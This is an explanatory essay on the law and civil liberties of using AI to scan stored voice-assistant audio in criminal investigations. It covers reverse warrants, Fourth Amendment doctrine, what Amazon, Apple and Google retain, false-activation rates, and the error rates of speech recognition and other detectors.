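# Searching voice-assistant audio with AI in criminal investigations: law and civil liberties

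## Voice assistants, the police and the question of searching everyone's audio

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google's assistant, is software that answers spoken requests through a speaker, phone or wearable device. Most designs wait for a wake word, such as "Alexa", then record what follows and send it to the company, which may keep it. Devices also mishear. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, points out that Amazon's Echo speaker could mistake "a Lexus in a way" for "Alexa". Companies can therefore hold short recordings from inside people's homes, some made by accident. Occasionally, the police have reason to think that a device recorded a crime. If they do not know which device it was or who owns it, may the government have a machine search all the recordings?

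American courts have not answered that question, which takes three forms that call for different answers. In a single-account demand, police ask for the recordings of one known person or household. Detectives investigating a death in a house, for example, might want whatever the kitchen speaker recorded that night. In a stored-audio scan, a program searches recordings that a company already holds from many users to find a crime or an unknown suspect. Police with a body and no leads might have the company check every recording made in the city that night for the victim's name. Under a live-listening order, devices capture audio that they would not otherwise record. A judge might order the company to switch on the microphone in a suspect's living room and pass on what it picks up.

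Police who make a single-account demand already have some reason to look at that household, and the demand exposes few people beyond the family and its visitors. In a scan, almost everyone whose speech is processed has nothing to do with the crime. A live-listening order may concern only one home, but it turns a product the household bought into a listening device and lets police hear conversations that nobody addressed to it.

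The scan is one kind of what lawyers call a reverse search. Ohm (2026), in *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act*, describes reverse searches as requests that a provider search its whole database to identify unknown people by where they were, what they did or what they looked up. A warrant for such a search is called a reverse warrant because police start from facts about the crime and ask the company which users match them. The two common kinds are the geofence warrant, for devices that were within a stated area at a stated time, and the keyword warrant, for people who typed a stated term into a search engine. Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, calls these searches digital dragnets and wants Congress to ban most of them.

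### What AI changes

Until recently nobody needed a rule about searching all of a company's audio, because nobody could have done it. Listening to a recording takes about as long as making it. If a company held ten minutes of recordings from each of a million households, one person would need roughly 167,000 hours to hear them all, or more than eighty years of full-time work. No police department would have devoted that much time to a single murder investigation.

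Speech-recognition software turns the same recordings into text, which a computer can quickly search for a name. A language model can sort the transcripts by what people seem to be talking about, so police need not guess the exact words. Other programs search the audio for sounds, such as a scream. The work still costs money, but it no longer requires many people to listen to the recordings.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI supports authoritarian practices, argues that states watched people long before AI, but that AI has sharply cut the cost and labour of doing so at scale. Its examples are government programmes such as China's Social Credit System, which are quite different from a search by an American detective with a warrant. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) is a closer comparison, since it concerned phone-location records that police obtained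 from Google. The majority noted that before the digital age, following a suspect for long was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". People came to expect that the police would not do it, and in the majority's view a new technology should not take that expectation away.

The same reasoning applies at least as well to conversations in the kitchen. But it is not conclusive, because cheap searches also let police investigate crimes they would otherwise have to drop, and a program that discards an innocent recording arguably intrudes less than a detective who listens to it.

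Stored audio also lets police search recordings made before they had a suspect, whereas a traditional wiretap starts after someone has become one. *Chatrie* repeats an earlier ruling's warning that the power to choose a target afterwards from stored records "runs against everyone", including people whom no one suspected when the company made the record. For audio, how far back police can search depends on how long the company keeps its recordings.

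In 2026, the wider worry became a public dispute between the federal government and the AI company Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing by Congress's research office, the dispute was reportedly partly about Anthropic's wish to keep its products from being used for mass domestic surveillance.

### Search, warrant, probable cause and particularity

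The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people, their homes, their papers and their belongings from "unreasonable searches and seizures". A warrant requires probable cause and must describe where officers will search and what they may seize. The Amendment restrains the government, so it does not cover a company that studies its own recordings to improve its product. But courts apply it to a private company that acts as the government's instrument or agent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) notes. This matters for a scan of stored audio, in which the company's computers would search the recordings and the police might see only the results.

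"Search" has a technical meaning in Fourth Amendment law. If what the police do is neither a search nor a seizure, the amendment does not require them to have a warrant, or even a good reason. Courts recognise two kinds of search.

The older kind of search is physical intrusion, in which officers enter or interfere with private property to get information, as when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Officers who enter a kitchen and take the speaker conduct a search in this sense, whatever they later find on it.

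The other kind comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had used an electronic device to listen in on a public telephone booth, obtaining only 18 minutes of recordings. The Supreme Court held that the Amendment "protects people, not places". Under the modern test that grew out of the case, the government also conducts a search when it breaches a reasonable expectation of privacy. The person must have tried to keep something private, and society must accept the expectation as reasonable.

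Recordings on a company's server raise the *Katz* question because police can get them without going near the house. The government would most likely answer with the third-party doctrine, under which people lose protection in information they voluntarily give to others. *Chatrie* and other recent rulings have narrowed that doctrine.

Under *Chatrie*, whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds, since an officer cannot know the results in advance. Police therefore could not defend a scan of a million households by saying that it found nothing about nearly all of them.

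A search is not necessarily illegal, because the Amendment forbids only unreasonable ones. When police are looking for evidence of a crime, a reasonable search generally requires a warrant, though there are exceptions, chiefly for emergencies. A warrant is an order from a judge or magistrate, independent of the police, authorising a stated search. The magistrate must find probable cause, which the Supreme Court defines as a "fair probability" that the search will turn up contraband or evidence of a crime. The Court has declined to reduce this to a formula or a percentage, but it does require that the materials sought are probably in the place officers want to search and will probably help to catch or convict someone.

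It is easy to picture grounds for searching the recordings from one house, such as when a neighbour heard shouting, a man is dead and there was a speaker in the room. Grounds for scanning everyone's recordings are much harder to picture. It may be enough that some recording among millions probably contains evidence, or police may need a reason to suspect each household whose recordings the software examines. *Chatrie* left the equivalent question about location records to a lower court.

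Particularity is the requirement that a warrant describe exactly what officers may search and seize. It was a response to English general warrants, which named an offence and left officials to decide whom to arrest and where to look. Hatred of general warrants was a main reason for adopting the Fourth Amendment, and opponents of reverse warrants say that police have reinvented them. Police who want data from a single account can satisfy the rule by naming the account, the dates and the crime. If they scan stored audio across accounts to identify an unknown person, they can name only the crime and the dates.

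A defendant who believes that police broke these rules can ask the court to exclude the evidence. The court may refuse if the officers relied in good faith on an invalid warrant. The trial judge in *Chatrie* held that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the location data because the officers had acted in good faith. Excluding evidence does little for people whose recordings a program examined but did not flag, since they would have no trial at which to object and might never learn of the search.

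### What police are known to have done

Police in the United States have obtained voice-assistant recordings from individual households, and the best-known cases involve a death in the home. The Marshall Project's *Your Home is Your...Snitch?* (2018) describes an early case in Arkansas, where Amazon resisted the prosecutors and the defendant then gave up the recordings himself. In November 2018 a New Hampshire court ordered Amazon to produce recordings from a murder victim's Echo. Techdirt's *Judge Says Amazon Needs To Hand Over Recordings* (2018) reports that the judge ruled without waiting for the defence, reasoning that the accused had no standing to object to a search of someone else's device.

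A year later, police in Hallandale Beach, Florida, were investigating the death of a woman who suffered a spear wound during an argument at home. Police Magazine reported that their search warrant referred to the Echo recordings, and GigaLaw's *Florida police get warrant for Amazon Echo recordings in murder case* (2019) quotes a police spokesman as saying "we did receive recordings".

Each of these demands concerned a single account. As of 6 December 2026, English-language sources, most of them American, had reported no stored-audio scan of voice-assistant recordings. Such scans may still have taken place, because courts can keep warrants sealed and English-language reporting may have missed police activity in other countries.

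Scans of typed words are well documented. According to the Congressional Research Service, when Google receives a keyword warrant, its employees write a query that matches the warrant's terms and run it against billions of daily search records. Google then removes the account identifiers and gives the matches to police, who decide which might be relevant before they learn any names. A company with transcripts of its users' speech could search them in much the same way.

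Google does not always comply with police requests. *Google challenges Las Vegas police's warrant as an "illegal general warrant"* (Aldrete, 2026) reports that the company is fighting a keyword warrant in a homicide case. The dispute was still live when the article appeared in October 2026, and its outcome will matter to anyone who holds searchable records of what people say.

Chatbot conversations are even closer to spoken requests. In September 2025, federal investigators in a child-exploitation case knew their suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about exchanges with ChatGPT, including a prompt about Sherlock Holmes meeting the character Q from *Star Trek*. The investigators obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had written that prompt. The Congressional Research Service cites the case as a sign that federal authorities may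 already have obtained at least one reverse warrant for chatbot data.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) shares the general alarm about reverse warrants but notes that this one was not a dragnet, because it sought one specific user and the affidavit gave ample grounds to link that user to the crime. It was still a reverse warrant, since the investigators started from words and worked back to a person, as they would in a scan. But the words were so odd that they could hardly have led to anyone else. A search of home recordings for "help" or "gun" would not have that safeguard.

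Companies have also developed automated listening for law enforcement outside voice assistants. The Marshall Project found that the speech-technology firm Nuance claimed in its 2018 advertising to help police and intelligence agencies search "millions of audio files". More recently, Flock Safety, a surveillance company best known for licence-plate readers, tried out a feature that listened for human distress through street microphones built to detect gunshots. Flock's first advertisements for the feature mentioned screaming. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that Flock had dropped it after objections from civil liberties groups and others. The microphones were in public streets, where people have a weaker claim to privacy than in a bedroom.

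A technique of this kind can become routine very quickly. According to figures in *Chatrie*, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Supreme Court did not rule until 2026 on whether such a demand was a search.

### Where an assessment has to start

A magistrate, legislator, company lawyer or defence lawyer considering a scan of voice-assistant audio would do well to find out what audio exists before turning to the Constitution. The company may not hold the data. In July 2025, for example, Google moved location records from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. The next question is what a program could find in the audio and how often it would flag innocent people.

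It is easiest to start with demands for one household's recordings, because these have already reached the courts. The next questions are whether a scan of stored audio is a search at all, and whether any warrant could cover many households. Orders to make devices listen raise separate problems, as do the ways police might get audio without a warrant. All of these questions need to be worked through before anyone can sensibly weigh the crimes a scan might solve against the harm to civil liberties, and draft rules to limit such scans.

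## Finding out what audio exists

A smart speaker's microphone picks up almost everything said near it, but very little of that sound reaches the company, which may then keep only a transcript.

### From the microphone to the server

An idle speaker holds the last moments of sound in a short memory buffer, which it constantly overwrites. A small program on the device checks this sound for the wake word. For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues in Germany took control of an Amazon Echo and decrypted the messages it exchanged with Amazon. They found that the program gave each possible wake word a score between 0 and 1. If the score was above 0.57, the Echo switched on its light and began sending audio; otherwise, no audio left the device. The threshold fell to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or handling a call, which made false activations more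 likely. Amazon may have changed these numbers since.

According to Amazon's FAQ *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the audio starts a fraction of a second before the wake word and stops once the software registers that the exchange is over. Meanwhile, Amazon's servers check for the wake word again with a more powerful program than the speaker can run. Schönherr and colleagues found that when this second check did not detect the word, the server stopped the upload after a second or two. A false activation that passed the check could easily send ten seconds or more. Apple, Google and Microsoft used similar checks.

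A clip that fails the second check may still be kept. Amazon and Google showed such clips to customers in their histories. Amazon has told customers since at least 2019 that it keeps false activations in the same way as other recordings, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in *Garner v. Amazon*, a lawsuit by people who live with Alexa devices. Police might find these clips more useful than ordinary requests, because the people in them did not mean to talk to the device.

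Speech-recognition software then turns the audio into text. Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) gives the example of a question about the weather in Menlo Park, which the software might also transcribe as "watt is the whether in men lo park". The software scores the candidates, and Amazon stores the highest-scoring one. A transcript is therefore a best guess, and nobody can check it if the company has discarded the audio. It also usually leaves out sounds that are not words, such as a crash or somebody crying in the background.

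Employees or contractors see or hear a small share of this material. Amazon says people review "an extremely small sample" of Alexa interactions to correct the software's mistakes. Google lets reviewers read interactions with its home assistant, but shares audio with them only if the user has separately agreed. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* allows only Apple employees to listen to audio, and only from users who have opted in. Apple normally keeps that audio for up to two years but may keep reviewed interactions longer, so a recording more than two years old may still exist because someone reviewed it.

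Deletion can also leave records behind. When a customer deletes an Alexa request, Amazon removes the recording and transcript but may keep a record of what Alexa did in response. For example, if someone asked Alexa to add bleach to a shopping list and then deleted the request, bleach could stay on the list. Amazon also warns that deletion takes time and may not reach copies it has separated from the account. The plaintiffs in *Garner* argued that Amazon had failed to delete some audio on request and had kept transcripts of audio it did delete. The judge assumed this was true for purposes of the motion but did not decide whether it was.

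The history that customers can see may also be incomplete. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) filmed smart speakers while playing television programmes to them. They found four activations that were missing from Amazon's and Google's customer logs, and in three of these cases the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. The researchers thought this too rare to suggest a significant risk of secret recording, but a defence lawyer should not treat the log as proof that no other audio exists.

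### What Amazon, Apple and Google keep

As of late 2026, adults who never touch the settings leave audio with Amazon but normally only text with Apple and Google. The companies' own privacy pages describe these arrangements:

| | Amazon (Alexa) | Apple (Siri) | Google (Gemini for Home) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where processing happens | Amazon's servers | The device for some requests, otherwise Apple's servers | Google's servers |
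| Audio kept by default | Yes, apparently until the customer deletes it | None | None |
| Transcripts kept by default | Yes, apparently until the customer deletes them | Up to two years, under a changing random identifier | 18 months |
| Main choices | Delete at any time; automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months; or save no audio, which leaves transcripts for 30 days | Delete the history on the device; opt in to let Apple store audio | Delete at any time; automatic deletion after 3, 18 or 36 months, or never; or turn history off, which leaves 24 hours |

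Amazon describes automatic deletion as something a customer can choose, which implies that it otherwise keeps recordings. That was the practice in 2019. Ganti's *Alexa Keeps Your Recordings Indefinitely Unless Manually Deleted* describes a letter in which an Amazon vice-president told Senator Chris Coons that the company kept recordings and transcripts until users removed them.

Google's terms cover Gemini for Home, the assistant it is gradually bringing to its speakers and displays. Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* gives the 18-month default and explains how to change it. If a household has turned its history off, police would have to act within a day of the crime. To fix technical problems, Google also temporarily stores transcripts of unidentified guests' requests.

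Apple's transcripts would be hard to search for a particular person. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, each transcript carries a random identifier that changes several times an hour and is not linked to the user's account. If detectives asked for a named suspect's Siri requests, Apple might be unable to identify them. A stored-audio scan limited to transcripts might find the right words without showing who said them. Some identifying information remains, because people say names and addresses aloud and Apple also stores the device's approximate location if the user has turned on location for Siri.

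A newer version of Siri may change where conversation history is stored. Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June, with a trial version due to reach users later in the year. It runs partly on the device and partly on what Apple calls Private Cloud Compute, servers that handle a request without storing personal data or letting Apple see it. But it also has an app that saves past conversations and copies them between a user's devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage service. HotHardware's *Apple's Siri Overhaul*, written before the launch, reported that users would be able to delete conversations after 30 days or a year, or keep them indefinitely. Apple's list of supported devices does not include its smart speaker, the HomePod, so these changes may not apply to it.

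Many people do not know their own settings. *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) cites a survey by Malkin and colleagues in which many smart-speaker owners were surprised that the company had saved their recordings permanently. Most users wanted shorter retention periods than the defaults. Some of the audio that a scan would search therefore exists because its owners did not know they could, or should, delete it.

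### The end of local processing on Echo speakers

Until 28 March 2025, some Amazon customers could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the device process requests itself. Amazon then withdrew the option, saying its new generative AI features needed its cloud's computing power. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that the setting worked on only three Echo models, for US customers who used English. Amazon said fewer than 0.03% of customers used it.

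*Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature* quotes Amazon's explanation that even with the option on, calls, messages and announcements still went to the cloud. Amazon moved the affected customers to "Don't save recordings", under which it processes the audio on its servers and then deletes it. Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, adds that these customers also lost voice ID, which recognises individual speakers. The change therefore added little to Amazon's stored audio, but it removed the only setting that stopped most requests from reaching the company as sound. Under the new setting, Amazon still keeps transcripts for 30 days.

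Alexa+, the generative AI version of the assistant, probably has more effect on what Amazon holds. Amazon groups related requests into a "chat" and counts the deletion period from the last request in it. If a customer has chosen a three-month period and continues a 1 March chat on 1 April, Amazon will keep the March request until July. Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* says that customers cannot delete Alexa+ recordings by voice and must use the settings.

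Joining Alexa+ also turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices, which lets people continue without repeating the wake word. A light shows when the device is recording, but people may go back to talking to each other while the microphone is still open. The device could then pick up ambient audio without a false wake-word detection. Jackson reports that Alexa+ was also designed to take in information from home cameras, emails and calendars, so a broad demand for "Alexa data" might cover much more than speech.

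### How often speakers record by mistake

The two main laboratory studies date from 2020. Dubois and colleagues wanted realistic speech they could replay exactly, so they used 134 hours of Netflix series containing more than a million words. They played it all twice in the United States and twice in Britain to smart speakers running assistants from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. They counted a false activation when a speaker lit up and the subtitles around that moment did not contain its wake word.

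The study's headline figure of 0.95 false activations an hour comes from the worst pairing of device and series, a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" exposed to *Riverdale*. With the wake word "Alexa", the worst series for the same model produced 0.38 an hour. On every device, at least half of the false activations lasted about four seconds or less. On Apple's HomePod, though, one in ten lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to capture a few sentences.

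Most of these mistakes were also hard to reproduce, since replaying the same scene usually did not activate the same speaker again. An expert witness who replays an argument to a speaker and gets no response has therefore shown very little about what the speaker did during the original argument.

Schönherr and colleagues put 11 speakers in a soundproof chamber and attached light sensors to them. They played 13 day-long samples of television, news and speech recordings twice, then replayed every suspected false activation ten times to confirm it. "Alexa" produced 99 false activations, while Google's speaker produced 16 and Apple's 8. The phrase "a lesson" could set off Alexa, and "a city" could set off Siri. The companies' second check missed about half of the mistakes, depending on the wake word, though Microsoft's caught nearly all of them.

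The smart speakers did not respond to about six hours of environmental noise, so a struggle in which nobody spoke would probably go unrecorded. However, a car horn in *The Simpsons* did activate Alexa.

More recent evidence comes from real homes. The plaintiffs in *Garner* cited evidence of one to three false activations per device per month, or hundreds of millions since Alexa's launch. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington also describes an internal Amazon estimate that a device checks for the wake word about 2.4 million times a month and gets roughly one in a million wrong, which works out at two to three errors a month. Amazon nevertheless avoided calling false activations "very rare" in public, because most people would eventually experience one.

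The chamber tests produced 99 false activations in 13 days, or between seven and eight a day. Much of the gap must come from the test conditions. The researchers played speech almost without pause about a metre from the device, whereas a smart speaker at home spends many hours in an empty or silent room. Amazon may also have improved its detectors since 2020, and its internal figures may omit false activations that its software did not recognise as mistakes. The monthly average is the better guide to how many accidental clips Amazon holds, but the chamber figures may be closer to what happens during a long, loud argument beside the device.

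### Lawsuits over what companies kept

Some of the stored recordings are of children. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in civil penalties for keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, in a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Amazon said that it had discussed its children's service with the agency before launch, and that parents could choose how long it kept recordings or have it keep none.

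Phone users have brought similar complaints about accidental recording. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that they accused Google of recording private conversations after false activations ("false accepts" in the lawsuit) and using those conversations to target advertising. Google denied wrongdoing. Apple agreed to a similar $95 million settlement in December 2024 and repeated a few weeks later that it kept no audio of Siri requests unless users opted in (Apple, 2025).

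A federal judge gave Google's settlement preliminary approval in March 2026. MLex's *Plaintiffs seek final approval for $68m Google Assistant privacy settlement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked for final approval in August. Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026) had listed a hearing for 1 October. The size of a settlement is a poor guide to how much accidental audio exists, since a company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

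*Garner* is closer to a ruling on the facts. The judge rejected the consumer-protection claims, partly because Amazon had told customers that false activations happen. But MLex's *Amazon fails to fully avoid US wiretapping case over Alexa recordings* (2026) reports that he let wiretapping claims continue over false activations that recorded people who lived with an Alexa device they had not registered. Riley's *Amazon Alexa Users Seek To Revive Class Deception Claims* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked him in April 2026 to restore the consumer-protection claims. The surviving claims illustrate how one customer's account can hold the voices of people who never accepted Amazon's terms.

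### The chance that a speaker recorded the crime

If we assume that a smart speaker makes 21 recordings a day and that each lasts 8 seconds, the recordings total 168 seconds, or about 0.2% of the day.

The chance of recording some part of a crime is higher than that, because most crimes last longer than an instant. A five-minute event will overlap a given recording if it begins at any point between 300 seconds before the recording starts and the moment the recording ends, which is a window of 308 seconds. Twenty-one such windows cover 6,468 of the 86,400 seconds in a day, or about 7.5%. Some windows may overlap, so the chance that a five-minute event beginning at a random time is at least partly recorded is about 7%.

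Measured use suggests a lower figure. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) reports 2,552 requests with responses from 15 Alexa speakers, each placed with older adults for four weeks. That is about six a day per speaker. If each recording still lasts 8 seconds, the chance of an overlap falls to about 2%. Doubling the length of the recordings barely changes this, because the event lasts so much longer than a recording of either length. The number of recordings matters much more, and a family with small children might well make more than the older people in this small study.

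False activations at the rate in *Garner* add almost nothing to the chance that the event was recorded. Even with three a month, each lasting ten seconds, the chance that one overlaps the event is about 1 in 2,800. The worst rate in Dubois and colleagues' study would raise that to about 8% for five minutes of constant talk, but few smart speakers are likely to activate falsely that often.

Crimes and requests do not happen at random times, either. If all six recordings fall within 16 waking hours, the chance that one overlaps a five-minute event in those hours is about 3%. The chance is much higher if the victim shouts to the assistant for help, and lower if people stop asking for music once a fight begins. Even an overlap may be of little use as evidence, since an 8-second recording covers less than 3% of the event and might contain only a request for a timer, with raised voices in the background.

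All of this depends on the company still having the recording. With Apple's or Google's default settings, there would normally be no audio to find, and the transcript might not include the raised voices in the background of the timer request.

### Devices that keep recording

Much more audio may exist if a device records without waiting for a wake word. Google's Nest cameras can store sound as well as video, and Google keeps it for 5, 10, 30 or 60 days, depending on the customer's subscription. Owners of the Nest Hub Max, a smart display with a built-in voice assistant, can set it to work as one of these cameras. A Nest Hub Max might therefore hold no audio or two months of it, depending on a setting that police could not see from outside.

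Other features fall in between. During a Gemini Live conversation, the microphone on a Google home device stays on so that anyone in the room can keep talking, then turns off after a short silence. A second-generation Nest Hub can listen for coughing and snoring through the night, but Google says that the sound stays on the device and that its servers receive only a record of each event. Police could not listen to the night's audio, but they might learn that someone coughed in the bedroom at three in the morning. Google warns that the feature can mistake another person's cough or snore for the owner's.

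Wearable recorders go wherever their owners go, so they capture conversations in other people's homes and workplaces. Companies market some of them as a way to keep a searchable record of the wearer's day. The first thing to establish about any such product is whether the company keeps the audio, a transcript or only a summary written by a language model. A summary might record that the wearer "argued with Sam about money" when neither used that word. A search for arguments would find that entry, but without the audio or a transcript no one could check whether the description was fair.

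If a device records all day and stays within range, it will capture the whole five-minute event, so the chance of an overlap rises from about 2% to 100%. The amount of innocent speech recorded rises even more. Six 8-second recordings total 48 seconds of audio a day, while continuous recording produces 24 hours, about 1,800 times as much. A camera that records continuously on a 60-day subscription would hold 1,440 hours.

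Whether police can get the crucial five minutes then depends mainly on how quickly they ask. If they take three weeks to learn that the camera exists, a recording kept under a 10-day subscription will already be gone, but a 30-day subscription will still have the entire event, along with almost everything else said in that room over a month.

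## Estimating what an automated search would find

A program that searched stored recordings for evidence of a crime would probably combine speech recognition, a language model to read the transcripts, and sound-event detection, which looks for noises such as gunshots, screams or breaking glass. It might also use speaker identification, which compares voices to estimate whether two recordings contain the same speaker. All of these make more mistakes in a noisy kitchen than on the clean recordings that most tests use.

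### Speech recognition across a room

Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on English recordings such as audiobooks, meetings and company earnings calls. In March 2026 the best system averaged 5.42%, or about one error for every 18 words spoken. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) puts the leaderboard's best score at about 4.4% by November.

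Most of that speech was recorded close to a microphone, but people may talk to a smart speaker from across the room. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber, then simulated how the recordings would sound across furnished rooms. Fifteen leading public models averaged 4.4% error close to the microphone. Across a room, the average was 10.1% with little background noise, 20.5% with more, and 41.3% with loud noise. Walking while talking added one to three percentage points.

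Commercial systems also have trouble with background noise. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested 11 mostly commercial systems on audiobook sentences recorded by a distant microphone in a real room. Error rates ranged from 10.3% to 50.4% across systems with a television on, and from 38.7% to 94.9% with several people talking in the background. In the second test, most systems' errors were mainly missing words, and no system transcribed what the background voices were saying.

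Real conversation is harder still to transcribe. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews two contests in which teams transcribed recordings from distant microphones, including some of dinner parties. Even the best entries had error rates above 30% on the hardest dinner-party recordings, although nearly all of them combined several recognisers. The error rate for requests addressed to a smart speaker is probably closer to Saini and colleagues' 10%, and the rate for ambient audio is probably closer to that for the dinner parties.

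When police search for an exact phrase, a single wrongly transcribed word can make them miss it. If errors fell at random, a three-word phrase would be transcribed correctly about 73% of the time at a 10% error rate, half the time at 20%, and a fifth of the time at 41%. In practice, errors tend to cluster, so the whole phrase would be correct somewhat more often.

### Accents, names and whispers

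Harrington and colleagues ran a version of Whisper, OpenAI's open-source speech recogniser, on recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. The recording conditions were good, with a quiet room, one speaker at a time, and microphones worn at the neck, but about 10% of the transcribed content was still wrong. The researchers checked each substituted word or phrase by hand and found that 88.5% lost the original meaning.

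About a quarter of the substitutions changed the meaning but made sense and sounded like what the man had said, so a person checking the transcript could easily miss them. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". In 17 otherwise correct passages, the software swapped one pronoun for another, as when "both of us" became "both of you". Criminal cases are usually disputes about who did something and whether they did it. All 13 men had regional accents, so the study does not show how much of the error was due to accent.

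Names are a particular problem, because a detective would often search for the name of a victim or a street. The software got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and otherwise produced words such as "Baffin", "Brazil" and "profile". *Beyond Word Error Rate* reports that one commercial system transcribed 81% of names correctly, compared with 91% of other words, though the gaps for the other systems could have been due to chance. Police could also search for words that sound like the name, but this would produce more false alarms.

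A scan would also miss more speech in some households than in others. The same researchers joined English sentences to sentences in other languages and set the software to expect only English. Three systems lost the other language in 86% to 99% of the recordings. Several systems wrote Urdu in the script used for Hindi, so a search for a word in Urdu script would miss it even if the software had recognized the word correctly. People who speak these languages at home would be less exposed to a scan, but the scan would be less likely to find crimes against them.

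Someone hiding from an attacker might whisper. In another part of the study, 107 people read the same passage normally and in a whisper. Several systems handled both almost equally well, but one missed nearly a third of the whispered words. The likely cause was a separate program that checks whether anyone is speaking before it passes the audio on. When the researchers relaxed that check in a smaller test, the system recovered most of the missing words.

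### Words that nobody said

That check is needed because a recogniser predicts the most likely words for the sounds it receives, so it may turn silence or noise into a fluent sentence. This error is called hallucination. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of Whisper on 630 clips without speech, including silence, music and everyday noises. It wrote words for 96.2% of them. Screening the clips with a speech detector first cut that to 1.3%, at a setting that could reject up to 10% of clips that did contain speech. A stricter setting reduces invented words but risks losing more real speech.

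*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a hallucination rate of 40.3% for a much larger Whisper model on clips without speech. It also cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper transcripts and judged roughly 38% of those cases potentially harmful or misleading. Other speech recognisers also hallucinate. *HALAS* (2026) reports hallucinations from every system tested, on between 21.4% and 43.8% of clips, but the clips come from a dataset built to study the problem, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary audio.

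Much of the text that speech recognition software invents would do no harm in a search for crimes. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that the same phrases kept recurring, and that a program could remove many of them by checking transcripts against a list. These phrases tend to be subtitle credits, applause markers and similar text that no one would mistake for evidence of a crime.

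A plausible guess at muffled speech is more dangerous. Harrington and colleagues found 69 passages that they could not reliably make out, and the software supplied text for 57 of them. Someone would have to listen to the recording to learn that the words were a guess, which is impossible if the company kept only the transcript.

### Voices, noises and meaning

Speaker-identification software turns a voice into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. The operator decides how close they must be to count as a match. Working out who spoke when within one recording is easier. In the contests that included the dinner parties, the best systems had an error rate of around 20% to 30% in assigning speaking time to each person. Many of those errors were about exactly when someone started or stopped speaking. But even some strong systems counted too many speakers in recordings of two-person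 interviews.

Finding one person among millions is much harder. Suppose police have a kidnapper's voice from a ransom call and compare it with the voices of 10 million account holders. If the software wrongly matches one stranger in a thousand, it will produce about 10,000 wrong names and at most one correct name. An 8-second clip also gives the software very little speech to compare, and relatives can sound alike.

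A sound-event detector cuts audio into short slices, scores each slice for the sounds it is trained to recognise, and flags any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more gunshots, but also wrongly flags more slammed doors as gunshots.

Laboratory tests can overstate how well such detectors work. Borodin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell speech from other sounds, and it separated their clips perfectly. They warn, however, that the training and test clips came from the same collections, so the result may not hold for recordings from elsewhere. A judge could ask whether a vendor tested its scream detector on recordings from homes not used in training. Even an excellent detector may flag a gunshot in a film, because the soundtrack does contain that sound.

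A language model can find a clip in which someone says "he won't wake up and there's blood everywhere", and it can consider the rest of the conversation, which a keyword search ignores. But a transcript usually leaves out tone and laughter, and it may not show whether a voice came from a person or a television. "I'm going to kill you" could come from an attacker, an annoyed sister, a crime drama or a child playing a video game. The transcript of an 8-second clip may contain no other clues, in which case a human reader couldn't tell which it was either.

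Some newer models process the audio directly, so they might detect the laughter, but they can also make things up. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tests two fairly small models of this kind. They rarely fabricated content when transcribing parliamentary speeches, but did so in up to 20% of cases on noisier telephone conversations. Larger models may well do better.

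Even a program that understood every word perfectly would raise some false alarms. Suppose that one innocent clip in 10,000 contained violent talk from a television, a joke or a game, with nothing to show where it came from. A set of 100 million clips would then include 10,000 that a careful reader might flag.

### Why most hits would be false

In one hypothetical case, police scan 100 million stored audio clips, of which 100 contain evidence of a real crime. The detector catches 90% of those and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one innocent clip in a thousand. In a second hypothetical case, police use the same detector on 50 clips recorded near a known shooting at about the right time, one of which is relevant.

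| | 100 million clips | 50 clips near a known shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant clips | 100 | 1 |
| True hits expected | 90 | 0.9 |
| False hits expected | About 100,000 | About 0.05 |
| Share of hits that are true | About 0.09% | About 95% |

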